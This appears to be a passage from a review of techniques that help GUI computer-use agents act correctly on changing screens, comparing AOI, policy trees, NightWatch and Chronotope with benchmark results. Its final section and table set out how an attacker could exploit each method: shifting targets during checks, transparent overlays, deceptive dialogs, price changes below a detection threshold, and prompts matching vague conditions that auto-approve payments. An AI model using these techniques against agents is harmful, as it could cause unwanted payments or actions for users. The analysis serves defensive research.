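AOI helps the agent understand what happened between two screenshots. It samples the screen about three times a second, adds as many as five pictures to the next observation, and transcribes any speech. The model also writes short notes about what it sees, and these remain available after the software drops the older pictures. On the full DynaCU-Bench, AOI raised the number of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed from 38 to 82 out of 100. Li and Shi attribute 19 of the 44 extra tasks to a better-organised prompt, which included a list of page elements. Su and colleagues removed that list so that every method would use only screenshots, and this may be one reason AOI did not help in their test.

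AOI doesn't cancel a pending action. In the calendar example, the agent would see the notice in the extra pictures only after it had deleted the booking, though they could help it recognise and undo the mistake. The extra processing also takes time, and Claude completed two of ten games with AOI but five without it. More pictures can even confuse a model. Gemini 3 Flash completed 45 tasks with the full method and 57 without the extra pictures.

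Another approach is to decide what to do before the screen changes. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has a model prepare a *policy tree* while the screen is quiet. The tree is a short list of conditions and actions, such as "if the prompt asks for F12, press F12". When a prompt appears, the same model only has to pick the matching entry, which takes about 0.3 seconds. If nothing matches, the software does nothing and the model plans again.

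In the main test, a prompt asked for one of three keys and disappeared after 0.65 seconds. The agent pressed the right key in time in 33 of 42 trials with a policy tree and in 21 without one, and never pressed a wrong key. On 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, the two methods performed about equally, one succeeding on six tasks and the other on seven. The tree helped on dashboards where the model could list the possible responses in advance. It did not help when the right value or position appeared only later, so it couldn't have helped the agent click the "Confirm" button that moved.

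Preparing actions in advance also caused a new kind of error. In another test, with five possible keys, Dong and colleagues varied how many entries the model could prepare. With room for exactly five, it never pressed a wrong key. With room for one, two or seven, it pressed wrong keys in 12 to 15 of 42 trials. With too few entries, the model wrote vague conditions such as "Prompt visible", which matched any prompt. With too many, it added entries for unknown prompts and gave them a default key. An agent that had prepared "if a payment prompt appears, press Enter" would approve any payment that appeared.

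### How the watchers might fare against an attacker

All four methods aim to make agents faster or more successful. None of the published tests includes an attacker, so the last column below is based on how each method works.

| Method | What it does if the target changes before the action | Time needed for the last check | What an attacker could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NightWatch | Cancels the action, at most twice per step | About 0.25 s | A third change, or a change during the check |
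| Chronotope | Updates the position or value | About 0.001 s | A copy of the target in another place |
| AOI | Lets the action go ahead | No check | Any change while the agent is thinking |
| Policy tree | Acts only if a prepared condition matches | About 0.3 s | A prompt that fits a vague condition |

NightWatch's last check takes about twice as long as the gap left by Jiang and colleagues' page monitor, so an attacker who knows when the click is coming has even more time.

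No check in the table would detect a fully transparent layer, however often the software captures the screen, so the watcher would also need a hit test.

NightWatch may also overlook small changes that matter. During the agent's reasoning, it calls the watcher only if at least 0.04% of a scaled-down picture has changed. If that picture is 480 pixels wide, the threshold is about 50 pixels, but a price rising from $500 to $700 might change only ten. The check before the click includes a question about different text at the target, so it could catch a new price on the button itself, but none of its questions covers a price elsewhere on the page.

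NightWatch's interruptions also share a risk with pre-action checks, because the new screenshot may show a deceptive dialog that the agent has to recognise.

Some screens also change too fast for the agent even without an attacker. In Su and colleagues' web test, 21 of the 49 tasks failed in every run, with or without NightWatch. The agent needed about nine seconds of reasoning per step on these tasks, and many of the notifications and games changed faster than that. NightWatch can cancel each outdated click, up to its limit, but the next click will be outdated too. A policy tree can respond in a fraction of a second if the model has already prepared the right action.
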